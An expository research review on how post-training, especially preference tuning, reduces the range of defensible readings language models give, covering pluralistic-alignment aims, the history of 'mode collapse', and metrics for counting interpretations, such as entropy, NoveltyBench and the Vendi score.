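# Loss of interpretive diversity from preference tuning, and ways to preserve it

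## What a range of readings is and what post-training does to a model

A language model can often answer a question in several defensible ways. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may reduce the number of these answers it gives, and researchers disagree about how much is lost and at which point in training. The sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" shows how one text can have two readings. His mother may want him to study law, and he ignores her so that he can follow his dreams. Or she may advise him to follow his dreams, and he ignores that advice. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) discuss this sentence in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, as part of a test set of ambiguous English that they built with linguists.

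Suppose a user asks a model ten times whether the son follows his dreams. If the model explains both meanings every time, it has high *coverage within an answer*, the share of defensible readings that a single answer presents. If it answers yes six times and no four times, it has a wide *spread across samples*, but a user who asks only once gets a confident answer and no hint of the other reading. A model that answers yes all ten times has neither, but it may still have *steerability*, the ability to give a particular reading faithfully when a user asks for it. Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models serve people with different values and views, treats these as separate aims. A model can lose one and gain another, so "diversity" alone is too vague to describe what training changes.

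A *reading* is one defensible interpretation of a text, verdict on a moral dilemma or position on an open question, whatever words express it. "He pursues what he loves, against his mother's wishes" and "She disapproves, but he follows his dreams anyway" are one reading in two wordings. "His mother ignores his advice" is an error, so a model loses no readings when it stops producing it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) similarly excludes cases where a word has several senses but one is clearly correct. It also separates ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact cutoff. The readings of an ambiguous word are fairly easy to list and count, but any count for a vague word is partly a matter of choice because of its borderline cases.

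One way to decide which readings are defensible is to show people the candidates. Liu and colleagues gave ambiguous examples to nine crowdworkers each and asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. When the workers had to choose a single label, their agreement was slight (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When the researchers spelled out each meaning and asked again, agreement rose to 0.67. On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every true interpretation of the ambiguous sentence. So people who disagree about an ambiguous text may each be able to see the other's reading, and a tally of first answers would not show this. But the workers were lenient, and also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were rough paraphrases made by machine translation into Yorùbá and back.

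A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning, so varied wording does not show that a model offers varied readings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model family. On story-writing prompts, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 in the raw model to 0.80 in a fully trained one, while a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

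Cautious phrasing can mislead in the same way. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) put 24 ambiguous social situations to three commercial assistants in March 2025. In one, a date laughed all evening and then left without mentioning another meeting. Of the 72 answers, 63 used words like "maybe" but built on one favoured interpretation, and only 9 met the authors' test for preserving the uncertainty. The test was strict, because an answer failed if any of its advice presupposed a reading, and one author did the coding. If we count only answers that settled on a single account of what happened, 29 collapsed the ambiguity. The authors didn't compare the assistants with their raw versions, so we can't tell from this study whether training caused the pattern.

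### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict text, most of it from the web, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The result, a *base model*, continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

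At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Different draws lead to different answers, so one model can produce both readings of the sentence about the mother. *Temperature* is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so a tester will normally see one answer even if the model divides probability evenly between readings. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, so unlikely readings and nonsense both appear more often.

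*Post-training* is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same next-token method as before. Lambert estimates that the early recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, had about 10,000 examples, mostly written by humans. The recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The model learns other patterns in the examples along with their format. If nearly every answer gives a single interpretation, the model learns to give only one.

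*Preference tuning* trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of example answers to copy. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward model scores each answer separately, so the score doesn't reflect whether the assistant has already given the same interpretation many times.

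A reward model only approximates human judgment, and an assistant optimized too hard against it ends up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore commonly add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the training reward as the assistant's answer probabilities move away from those it had at the start of this stage. A coefficient, written λ here and β in many papers, sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. In the standard recipe, that starting point is the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty can slow further narrowing, but it does not push the model to recover a reading that fine-tuning has already made rare.

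*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and a reference copy of the starting model serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF "with fewer moving parts".

Many recent models also go through *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. A program sets the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, or by running code against tests. Human preferences don't affect this reward, but a correct answer earns the full reward whether or not the model could have reached it another way. An ambiguous sentence has no known answer to check against, so this training affects how a model interprets one only through changes that carry over from other tasks.

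### Why some narrowing is the purpose

A base model's variety includes a lot that nobody wants. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) uses mathematics to illustrate that diversity is not always desirable, since a good assistant gives the right answer to a sum every time. If the evidence puts a claim at 80%, an assistant that always answers "probably" serves its users better than one that answers "yes" four times in five and "no" on the fifth. Developers also want fewer harmful answers and fewer irrelevant digressions. Even Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who worry about models fixing the meaning of contested words, grant that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful.

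Lake and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety was worth having. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 434 short controversial questions. GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness 2.21 out of 5 and the chat model's 4.78. The chat model was more repetitive, with a vocabulary overlap of 0.36 between repeated answers to the same question, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But it also presented both sides of a question within one answer much more often. On a separate set of open-ended questions, when a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, the base answer was usually low quality. Lake and colleagues concluded that quality control and the merging of several views into one answer largely explain the apparent loss. The evidence is good for those questions, but it comes from small models that are now old, and labeling an answer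 "both sides" doesn't reveal whether a third position has dropped out.

Later work found that the share of lost variety due to fewer wrong answers depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among correct answers only. On a programming test, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct answers, so nearly all of it came from fewer errors. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83.4% remained.

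This method needs an answer key, which ambiguous texts, moral dilemmas and open questions don't have. Someone has to judge which of the missing answers were defensible before calling their absence a loss. Ordinary quality scores do little to reveal such a loss because they rate answers one at a time, and a fluent explanation of how the son defies his mother looks complete to a reader who hasn't thought of the alternative. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) presents a dilemma between base models, which have high diversity and low quality, and aligned models, which have the reverse. The trade-off may be less severe for readings, because the quality of an answer is distinct from the number of defensible interpretations behind it.

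### How the worry arose

Unwanted narrowing is usually called *mode collapse*, which means that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities although others are valid. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator that tended to repeat a few types of picture. *Model collapse* is a different problem, the decay that sets in when developers train generation after generation of models on text that earlier models produced. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that rare material progressively disappears under such training. Mode collapse can result from a single round of post-training, even on examples that people wrote.

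The phrase "mode collapse" spread among language-model researchers through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post of 8 November 2022 by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture who writes as janus. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with the base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. These replies had no spread, and they had little coverage because they acknowledged several views without describing any. When janus asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

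The post's original title ended "due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus had learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI then disclosed that the method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The post's observations still held, but it had attributed them to the wrong training method. RLHF could not be ruled out as an indirect cause, however. According to a commenter on the correction, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came mainly from previously trained models, and some of those may have gone through RLHF.

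In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the bias toward 97 was gone. The post suggested that the KL penalty had preserved the model's variety. One commenter objected that the test measured the wrong thing, since a model can have many options for each next word and still end every story the same way. The commenter cited an anecdote from janus's post about a model that OpenAI researchers had over-trained to produce positive sentiment, whose stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The objection seems right for readings, because an interpretation belongs to a whole answer and a single token rarely reveals it.

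Neither post measured readings, and a favourite number is not an interpretation. Controlled comparisons of training stages began to appear later in 2023. They bear on whether post-training, and preference tuning in particular, removes defensible readings as well as errors and, if so, how developers and users can keep or recover those readings without bringing back the errors.

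## Deciding which range of readings a model should give

Before claiming that a model lost some readings in training, a researcher has to decide which readings the model ought to give, and in what form. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three possible aims for a developer. An *Overton* model puts every reasonable answer into a single response. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully takes whatever perspective someone requests, such as a school of philosophy or a particular value. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

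### One dilemma under three aims

Suppose a user writes, "My brother told me in confidence that he has stopped taking his heart medication. Should I tell his wife?" At least three verdicts are defensible. The user could tell her, because his life may be at risk, or keep the secret, because the decision is his, or press him to tell her himself. Suppose also that in a survey 50% of people choose telling her, 30% pressing him and 20% keeping the secret. Three imaginary models might behave like this:

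| Model | Answers to the plain question, asked ten times | Answer when the user asks for the case for secrecy | Aim met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three verdicts, explained every time | All three verdicts again | Overton |
| B | "Tell her" about five times, "press him" three times, "keep the secret" twice | The same mix as before | Distributional |
| C | "Tell her" ten times | A good argument for keeping the secret | Steerable |

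Each model meets only one of the three aims. Model A never gives a verdict, so it has no verdict frequencies to compare with the survey. Model B's verdict frequencies match the survey, but each user gets a single verdict. Model C can argue for secrecy, but only for a user who already knows to ask for that.

The Overton aim requires coverage within an answer, while the distributional aim requires a particular spread across samples, which need not be wide. A model that gave each verdict a third of the time would vary more than model B but match the survey less closely. If 98% of people agreed on a verdict, a distributional model would hardly vary.

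The right aim depends on the job. Someone piloting a survey wants model B, and a debate coach wants model C. The person with the brother probably needs model A's answer first and model C's ability afterwards, and one system can have both. How to test steering also depends on the request. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, an ethical framework may allow only one faithful verdict on a dilemma, while the members of a population may disagree about it. A verdict given in response to "answer as a strict utilitarian" can therefore be judged wrong, which is usually not possible with "answer as a nurse would". A broad label like "nurse" can also encourage stereotypes.

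### Whose readings count

Surveying different people can change the result as much as choosing a different aim. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, separates the aim from the *human reference*, the named group of people whose judgments define success. This group may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band.

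Their hypothetical example shows why a developer has to name the group. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model answers yes 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Averaged over both groups, the people and the model each say yes half the time, so the match looks perfect, but within each group the model's yes rate is off by 60 percentage points. Averaging can hide the same kind of error in any claim that a model "reflects public opinion". Using smaller groups can help, but it makes each estimate less certain because each group has fewer respondents.

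The other two aims also need a reference. Three verdicts on the brother's secret might seem complete in one country but omit an obvious fourth in another, where people would take the matter to the head of the family. Researchers have barely tested for such omissions. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both an aim and a human reference based on real people's responses. Four of them evaluated the Overton aim, all using a whole population as the reference. None checked whether a many-sided answer covered the views of a particular country or subgroup.

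If a developer doesn't name a reference group, the people who rate answers during training become one by default. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that these workers' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide alignment, although managers or clients often decide which values the workers should prioritize. OpenAI looked beyond raters for *Collective alignment* (2025), surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its written policy, and it changed the policy in places where some of them disagreed. The survey is useful evidence about rules of conduct but weaker evidence about readings, since people can approve of a rule such as "be objective" and still disagree about what an objective answer would include.

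A reference doesn't have to give every person equal weight. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should win as much approval as possible from each side, with the same percentage of each side agreeing that it fairly includes their view. Suppose one side has 70% of the population. An answer approved by 90% of that side and 20% of the other has 69% approval overall. An answer approved by 60% of each side has only 60% overall, but it is the better answer under Stray's rule. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but someone must first decide what the sides are, and a position that belongs to neither side gets no protection.

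### Which prompts call for more than one reading

Sorensen and colleagues reserve plurality for questions without a single *correct* answer, meaning one that can be verified conclusively or that the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would accept. A *reasonable* answer is one that is supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or accepted by a large part of the population. Both definitions allow agreement to stand in for evidence, which is a problem because large parts of a population can believe something false. The crowdworkers in Liu and colleagues' study, for example, accepted nearly half of the decoy readings. It seems safer to ask first what could settle the question, and to rely on agreement only when nothing else can.

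In "Anna told Maria that she had won the prize," "she" could be either woman, though the writer presumably meant one of them. If an earlier sentence mentions that Maria had not yet opened the jury's letter to her, the context strongly suggests that "she" is Maria. Without such a clue, the model should give both readings or ask which is meant. Matching how often readers think "she" is Anna would not help anyone work out who won.

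More information does not narrow the range of readings of a poem in the same way. Many readers take Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" as praise of independence. Others read it as gentle mockery of people who explain their lives in hindsight, because the speaker admits that the two roads were about equally worn. Learning what Frost intended would not settle this for readers who think a poem can mean more than its author planned. The words still rule out some readings, such as one in which the speaker goes back and tries the other road, however many people believe it. For a poem, a model should cover the readings that can explain the lines, including unpopular ones, because an unpopular reading may explain them best.

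People can agree on the facts about a policy and still disagree about what to do. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets broadly, expand them with exemptions or keep the current access. Traffic data can refute a claim supporting one of these positions, but cannot settle how much a quiet street matters compared with a short walk for someone with limited mobility. An answer should present the range of positions, but give a range of traffic figures only as wide as the evidence supports.

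A factual question such as "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?" has one answer, so any variety in a model's answers is error. Some questions look factual but depend on a definition. For example, the Second World War began in 1939 or in 1937, depending on whether the war between Japan and China counts as its start. The right response states the definition along with the date.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang et al., 2026) describes signals that a single quick answer is the wrong response. Aims that normally go together may conflict, as loyalty and safety do in the brother's case. People with a legitimate stake may disagree, as they do about the streets. The model may also lack information it needs, as with the pronoun. Bao, Huang and colleagues wrote 91 prompts with such features and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty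 properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts were synthetic and the paper presents the test as a demonstration, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The signals also don't cover the poem, where no information is missing and there are no stakeholders, which the paper defines as people materially affected by a decision.

One proposed way to detect ambiguity is to measure the model's own uncertainty about meaning. But a model that training has narrowed to one reading may show no uncertainty about an ambiguous sentence, so the method would fail on the models that need it most. Disagreement among people is a better signal, if developers keep the examples on which people disagreed.

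### The case for a narrow default

Someone seeking advice has good reason to dislike model B. Two sisters could ask it about the same brother on the same evening, and it would tell one that she must speak and the other that she must not, though nothing about their situations explained the difference. Equal treatment seems to require giving the same answer to the same question, and a company that has to vouch for its product needs to know what it will say. Sorensen and colleagues agree that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control. They also cite research finding that models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice affects users' later judgments.

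These objections are strong against random verdicts but much weaker against a range of readings, because model A gives both sisters the same three verdicts and is as predictable as model C. Equal treatment also requires more than giving everyone the same answer. If everyone gets the answer "tell her", people who put confidentiality first get advice based on someone else's values.

A better argument for narrowness is that people often need a decision. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) discusses a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse, whose specialist appointment is six weeks away and who can't afford more time off work. Separate answers about medical caution, money and scarce appointments would leave the patient to weigh these concerns. The paper proposes that the system weigh them, make one recommendation, perhaps to ask the clinic for a reassessment through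 its existing procedure, and explain its reasons. This works because medicine has a rule that the risk of serious harm comes first. No comparable rule ranks a brother's trust against his wife's right to know, so a single recommendation in that case depends on a value judgment, which the answer should at least state.

### The case for range

A model with a fixed default gives the same opinion to everyone who asks, so it can influence many more people than a friend with fixed opinions can. A test before the 2026 US midterm elections gives an idea of how uniform such answers can be. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while Grok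 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, named the Republican in 92%. Local opinion had a limited effect, as GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

The instruction ruled out a balanced answer, so the test does not show how either model would respond to an ordinary voter. OpenAI also objected that the researchers used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Still, the result suggests how a short, decisive format can affect answers to a contested question. It is not a reason to want more spread across samples, though. A model that named each party's candidate half the time would be neutral on average, but each voter would get one name picked at random. The worry about influence is a reason for a model to cover the considerations on both sides or decline to choose.

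Minority views are a similar case. If 5% of people hold a view, a model that always gives the most common answer never mentions it, and a model that matches frequencies mentions it to one user in twenty. Only a model that covers the range of views in each answer mentions it to everyone, and it has to avoid making the view look better supported than it is. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. Standard preference-tuning methods work against that exposure when they fit a model to an average preference and treat the differences between people as noise.

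### Criticisms from sociology and literary studies

Ratto and colleagues object to frequency matching on sociological grounds. Inequality shapes which opinions people form and which ones surveys record, so a model that copies the frequencies may reproduce existing biases and exclusions while appearing neutral. A better sample would help if the survey about the brother reached few people with heart disease, but not if patients have learned to defer to doctors and relatives, because their answers would still reflect that deference. They suggest weighting views by expertise and fairness as well as by how many people hold them, and showing users where the views came from.

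The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its remedy shifts the problem to choosing the weights, which the paper acknowledges is a policy choice. The strength of its objection also depends on the model's purpose. A researcher simulating a survey wants the population's actual opinions, so a corrected distribution would be wrong. For advice, the objection is persuasive, and it also applies to Overton answers if "reasonable" means popular. It doesn't support a narrow default, which would entirely leave out the view of the 20% who favour secrecy.

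The literary critics Hua and Raley (2026) make a different complaint in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*. They argue that developers train models to write text that readers can fully absorb at once and that "leaves no residue that might compel reinterpretation". In 2019, the early model GPT-2 continued the opening of an invented news story about unicorns in the Andes and gave the animals four horns. Given the same opening in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 explained that unicorns are mythological. The reply is accurate, but part of the failure is that the model mistook the start of a story for a factual question.

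Hua and Raley's complaint is mostly about the readings that a model's own prose allows, but they extend it to a model's readings of other texts when they argue that summarizing or classifying a work does the reader's interpreting in advance. On this view, even a list of every good reading of Frost's poem could do harm by sparing the reader the work of finding them. That seems right for a student of poetry, but not for a tenant who wants to understand a lease. The evidence is also thin. Hua and Raley compare chosen examples, and they need their own ingenuity to find meaning in a rambling GPT-2 horror story. They grant that a determined reader can reinterpret aligned text too, and that unaligned models were often dull. Their strongest point is that a score can show that a text is unusual, but someone has to read it to decide whether the oddity is an error or an invention.

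### What the developers' written policies ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines an objective default with steerability. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which summarizes the version of 29 October 2026, the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. For example, a user who sounds religious should not automatically get a religious verdict on the brother's secret. This protects users from flattery, but "objectively" could mean setting out every defensible position or only reporting the evidence.

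The policy is more definite about unclear requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where it can, and seek clarification when it needs to. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. None of these provisions requires the model to match the frequencies of different readings in a population. They describe what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

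Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character probably gives the model more discretion over when to offer several readings, which makes compliance harder to check from the text alone. Anthropic does publish results for political even-handedness. Three current Claude models scored 99% on its own evaluation, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, then gave two of those models 36 pairs of mirror-image political prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. Such pairs test whether a model treats opposing requests alike, so a model could pass all of them by arguing equally well for each side on request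 without ever mentioning a third position.

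## Measuring the range of readings

Measuring a model's range means listing the defensible readings and counting how often each one appears. Take the user whose brother has secretly stopped his heart medication, and add a fourth defensible verdict, which is to speak to his doctor. Suppose a researcher surveys people about this dilemma, then puts it to a model twenty times before preference tuning and twenty times after, with these hypothetical results:

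| Verdict | People | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell his wife | 40% | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Press him to tell her | 30% | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Keep the secret | 20% | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Speak to his doctor | 10% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Tuning seems to have removed two of the model's verdicts. The apparent size of the loss, and whether it is real, depend on how the researcher collected the answers, sorted them and turned them into a number.

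### Collecting and sorting the answers

The researcher should set the prompt and the human reference before looking at any answers. Otherwise they could easily choose a list of verdicts that happens to suit the model. The people surveyed should also see the same words as the model. Someone who reads "Should I tell his wife?" may never think of the doctor, while someone who reads "What should I do?" might.

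The next step is to draw K answers, each in a new conversation so earlier answers can't influence later ones, and to report the temperature. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. They describe this as the best case for diversity because most commercial interfaces default to narrower settings. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every version of Olmo 3, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature isolates the effect of training, but the results may not describe the models as people normally run them.

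The next step is to sort the answers into readings. Sorting by hand is slow, but two people can sort the same answers separately and report how often they agree. A faster method is to use an *entailment classifier*, a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses such a classifier to group answers, treating two as having the same meaning if each follows from the other. This rule is strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals that the rule separates because one adds "like humans and dogs". The rule would probably also separate "tell her" from "tell her, but warn him first", which count as the same verdict here.

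A large language model can also match each answer to the list of verdicts. It needs the options "none of these" and "more than one", or it will force answers that fit no single verdict into one. Long answers may first need their opinions extracted. *More Is Not More* (2026), which measures opinion diversity in simulated discussions, uses a model to do this so that remarks like "I agree with your point" don't affect the comparison. Human annotators checked 398 samples and found a precision of 98.2%, which suggests that the model rarely invents opinions, but precision doesn't measure how many it overlooks.

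### Counting readings

Let pᵢ be the share of answers that give reading i. The *entropy* of the answers is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when every answer gives the same reading, and it grows as the answers spread more evenly over more readings. Before tuning, the four terms are 0.35, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.15, so H is 1.14. After tuning, H is 0.50. These values are hard to picture, so researchers often use exp(H), the *effective number of readings*. Four equally frequent readings give exactly 4. In the example, the effective number falls from 3.13 before tuning to 1.65 after.

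Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends to cases where some species resemble each other. Hill numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare species, or here to rare readings. One is a plain count, which gives a reading seen once as much weight as one seen ten times. Another is 1/C, where C = Σ pᵢ² is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers give the same reading. It depends mostly on the common readings.

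| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings seen | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| exp(H) | 3.13 | 1.65 | 3.60 |
| 1/C | 2.74 | 1.47 | 3.33 |

If the single "speak to his doctor" answer had been "tell his wife" instead, the count before tuning would fall by 25%, exp(H) by 15% and 1/C by 12%. The plain count is therefore the most sensitive to a change in one answer. Temperature also affects the results. If the verdict depended entirely on one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would cut exp(H) from 3.13 to about 2.5 without any training.

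*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means equal diversity, and a higher ratio means the model is too narrow. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.22 to 2.27. In the paper's test of four models writing programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than the human programmers did.

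Effective numbers also ignore *which* readings are common. A model that told users to speak to the doctor 40% of the time, keep the secret 30%, press him 20% and tell his wife 10% would have the same effective number as the people surveyed, with the popularity of the verdicts reversed. *Total variation distance* detects this. With hᵢ for the share of people who choose reading i, it is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − hᵢ|

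Before tuning, the model differs from people by 10, 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.10. After tuning, the differences are 40, 10, 20 and 10 points, and the distance is 0.40, which means 40% of the tuned model's answers would have to switch to another verdict to match the survey. The model with the reversed verdicts is also 0.40 away.

This distance counts every switch between answers equally, although pressing the brother to confess is closer to telling his wife than keeping the secret is. It is also rarely zero in a small sample. With twenty draws, a model whose true frequencies matched the survey exactly would still score about 0.14 on average, so the 0.10 before tuning is not evidence of a mismatch. The 0.40 after tuning is far above what sampling noise would usually produce.

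### How NoveltyBench counts distinct answers

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Its main score, *distinct*, is the number of groups that a model's ten answers fall into. Two answers belong in different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each of a model's answers in turn with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none do.

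A perfect classifier would count four groups in the example before tuning and two after. It would also count four if the twenty answers were split evenly among the four groups, because the score ignores how many answers fall in each group. The paper reports the actual classifier's accuracy on the 100 held-out test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

Even modest classifier errors matter at the low end of the scale. If a classifier wrongly separated one in ten pairs of answers that mean the same, independently each time, ten answers with a single meaning would form 1.6 groups on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 in the published results, so classifier errors may account for much of a score that low.

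Some of the prompts, such as one that asks for the roll of a 20-sided die, don't involve interpretation. For ambiguous texts and dilemmas, the method of grouping answers is more useful than the benchmark's overall score.

A second score, *utility*, takes quality into account:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᴷ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one. The patience p is the chance that a user asks for another answer, and the researchers set it at 0.8. With ten answers, the first carries 22% of the weight and the tenth 3%. A reward model, the same kind of network that preference tuning uses, rates the quality, so an unusual but defensible reading may get a low rating.

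### Comparing answers without sorting them

Several measures skip the sorting and compare answers in pairs. Many use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two answers, dᵢⱼ, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. *Mean pairwise embedding distance*, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* defines it, averages over all pairs:

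D = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, for i < j

Twenty answers form 190 pairs. If answers with the same verdict were always 0 apart and answers with different verdicts always 1 apart, D would fall from 0.67 to 0.34 in the example. Real embeddings separate verdicts much less cleanly. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) took correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact. The contradictory versions still had an average embedding similarity of 0.91. "Tell his wife" and "don't tell his wife" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may put them close together too.

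Changes in wording can even make D rise when the number of readings falls. Suppose answers with different verdicts are 0.30 apart. Answers with the same verdict are 0.05 apart before tuning, because the model repeats stock phrases, and 0.20 apart afterwards, because it has learned to vary them. D then rises from 0.22 to 0.23 while the effective number of readings falls by almost half.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common choice. They tested whether each of 21 measures could rank collections of 10,000 items by the number of categories, how evenly items filled them and how far apart they were. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three, and one they call graph entropy did best overall. Individual results changed with the embedding model. Their texts were Wikipedia sentences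 sorted by topic, so the test doesn't show which measure best separates opposing verdicts on a single topic.

The embedding also determines what kind of diversity is measured. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 written by language models on the same prompts. With an embedding of meaning, the two sets were about equally diverse, with a mean distance of 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an embedding of style, the human essays were much more diverse, with a mean distance of 0.348 compared with 0.089 for the models.

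The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turns similarities into an effective number. The researcher fills a K-by-K table with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides it by K and computes its eigenvalues μᵢ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how many independent patterns the table contains. The score is

V = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

If similarity is 1 within a verdict and 0 between verdicts, V equals the effective number of readings exactly, 3.13 before tuning and 1.65 after. If different verdicts are 0.91 similar, as in the test of changed facts, V for the same answers is 1.31 before tuning and 1.14 after. V still falls, but it makes the base model appear to give hardly more than one verdict.

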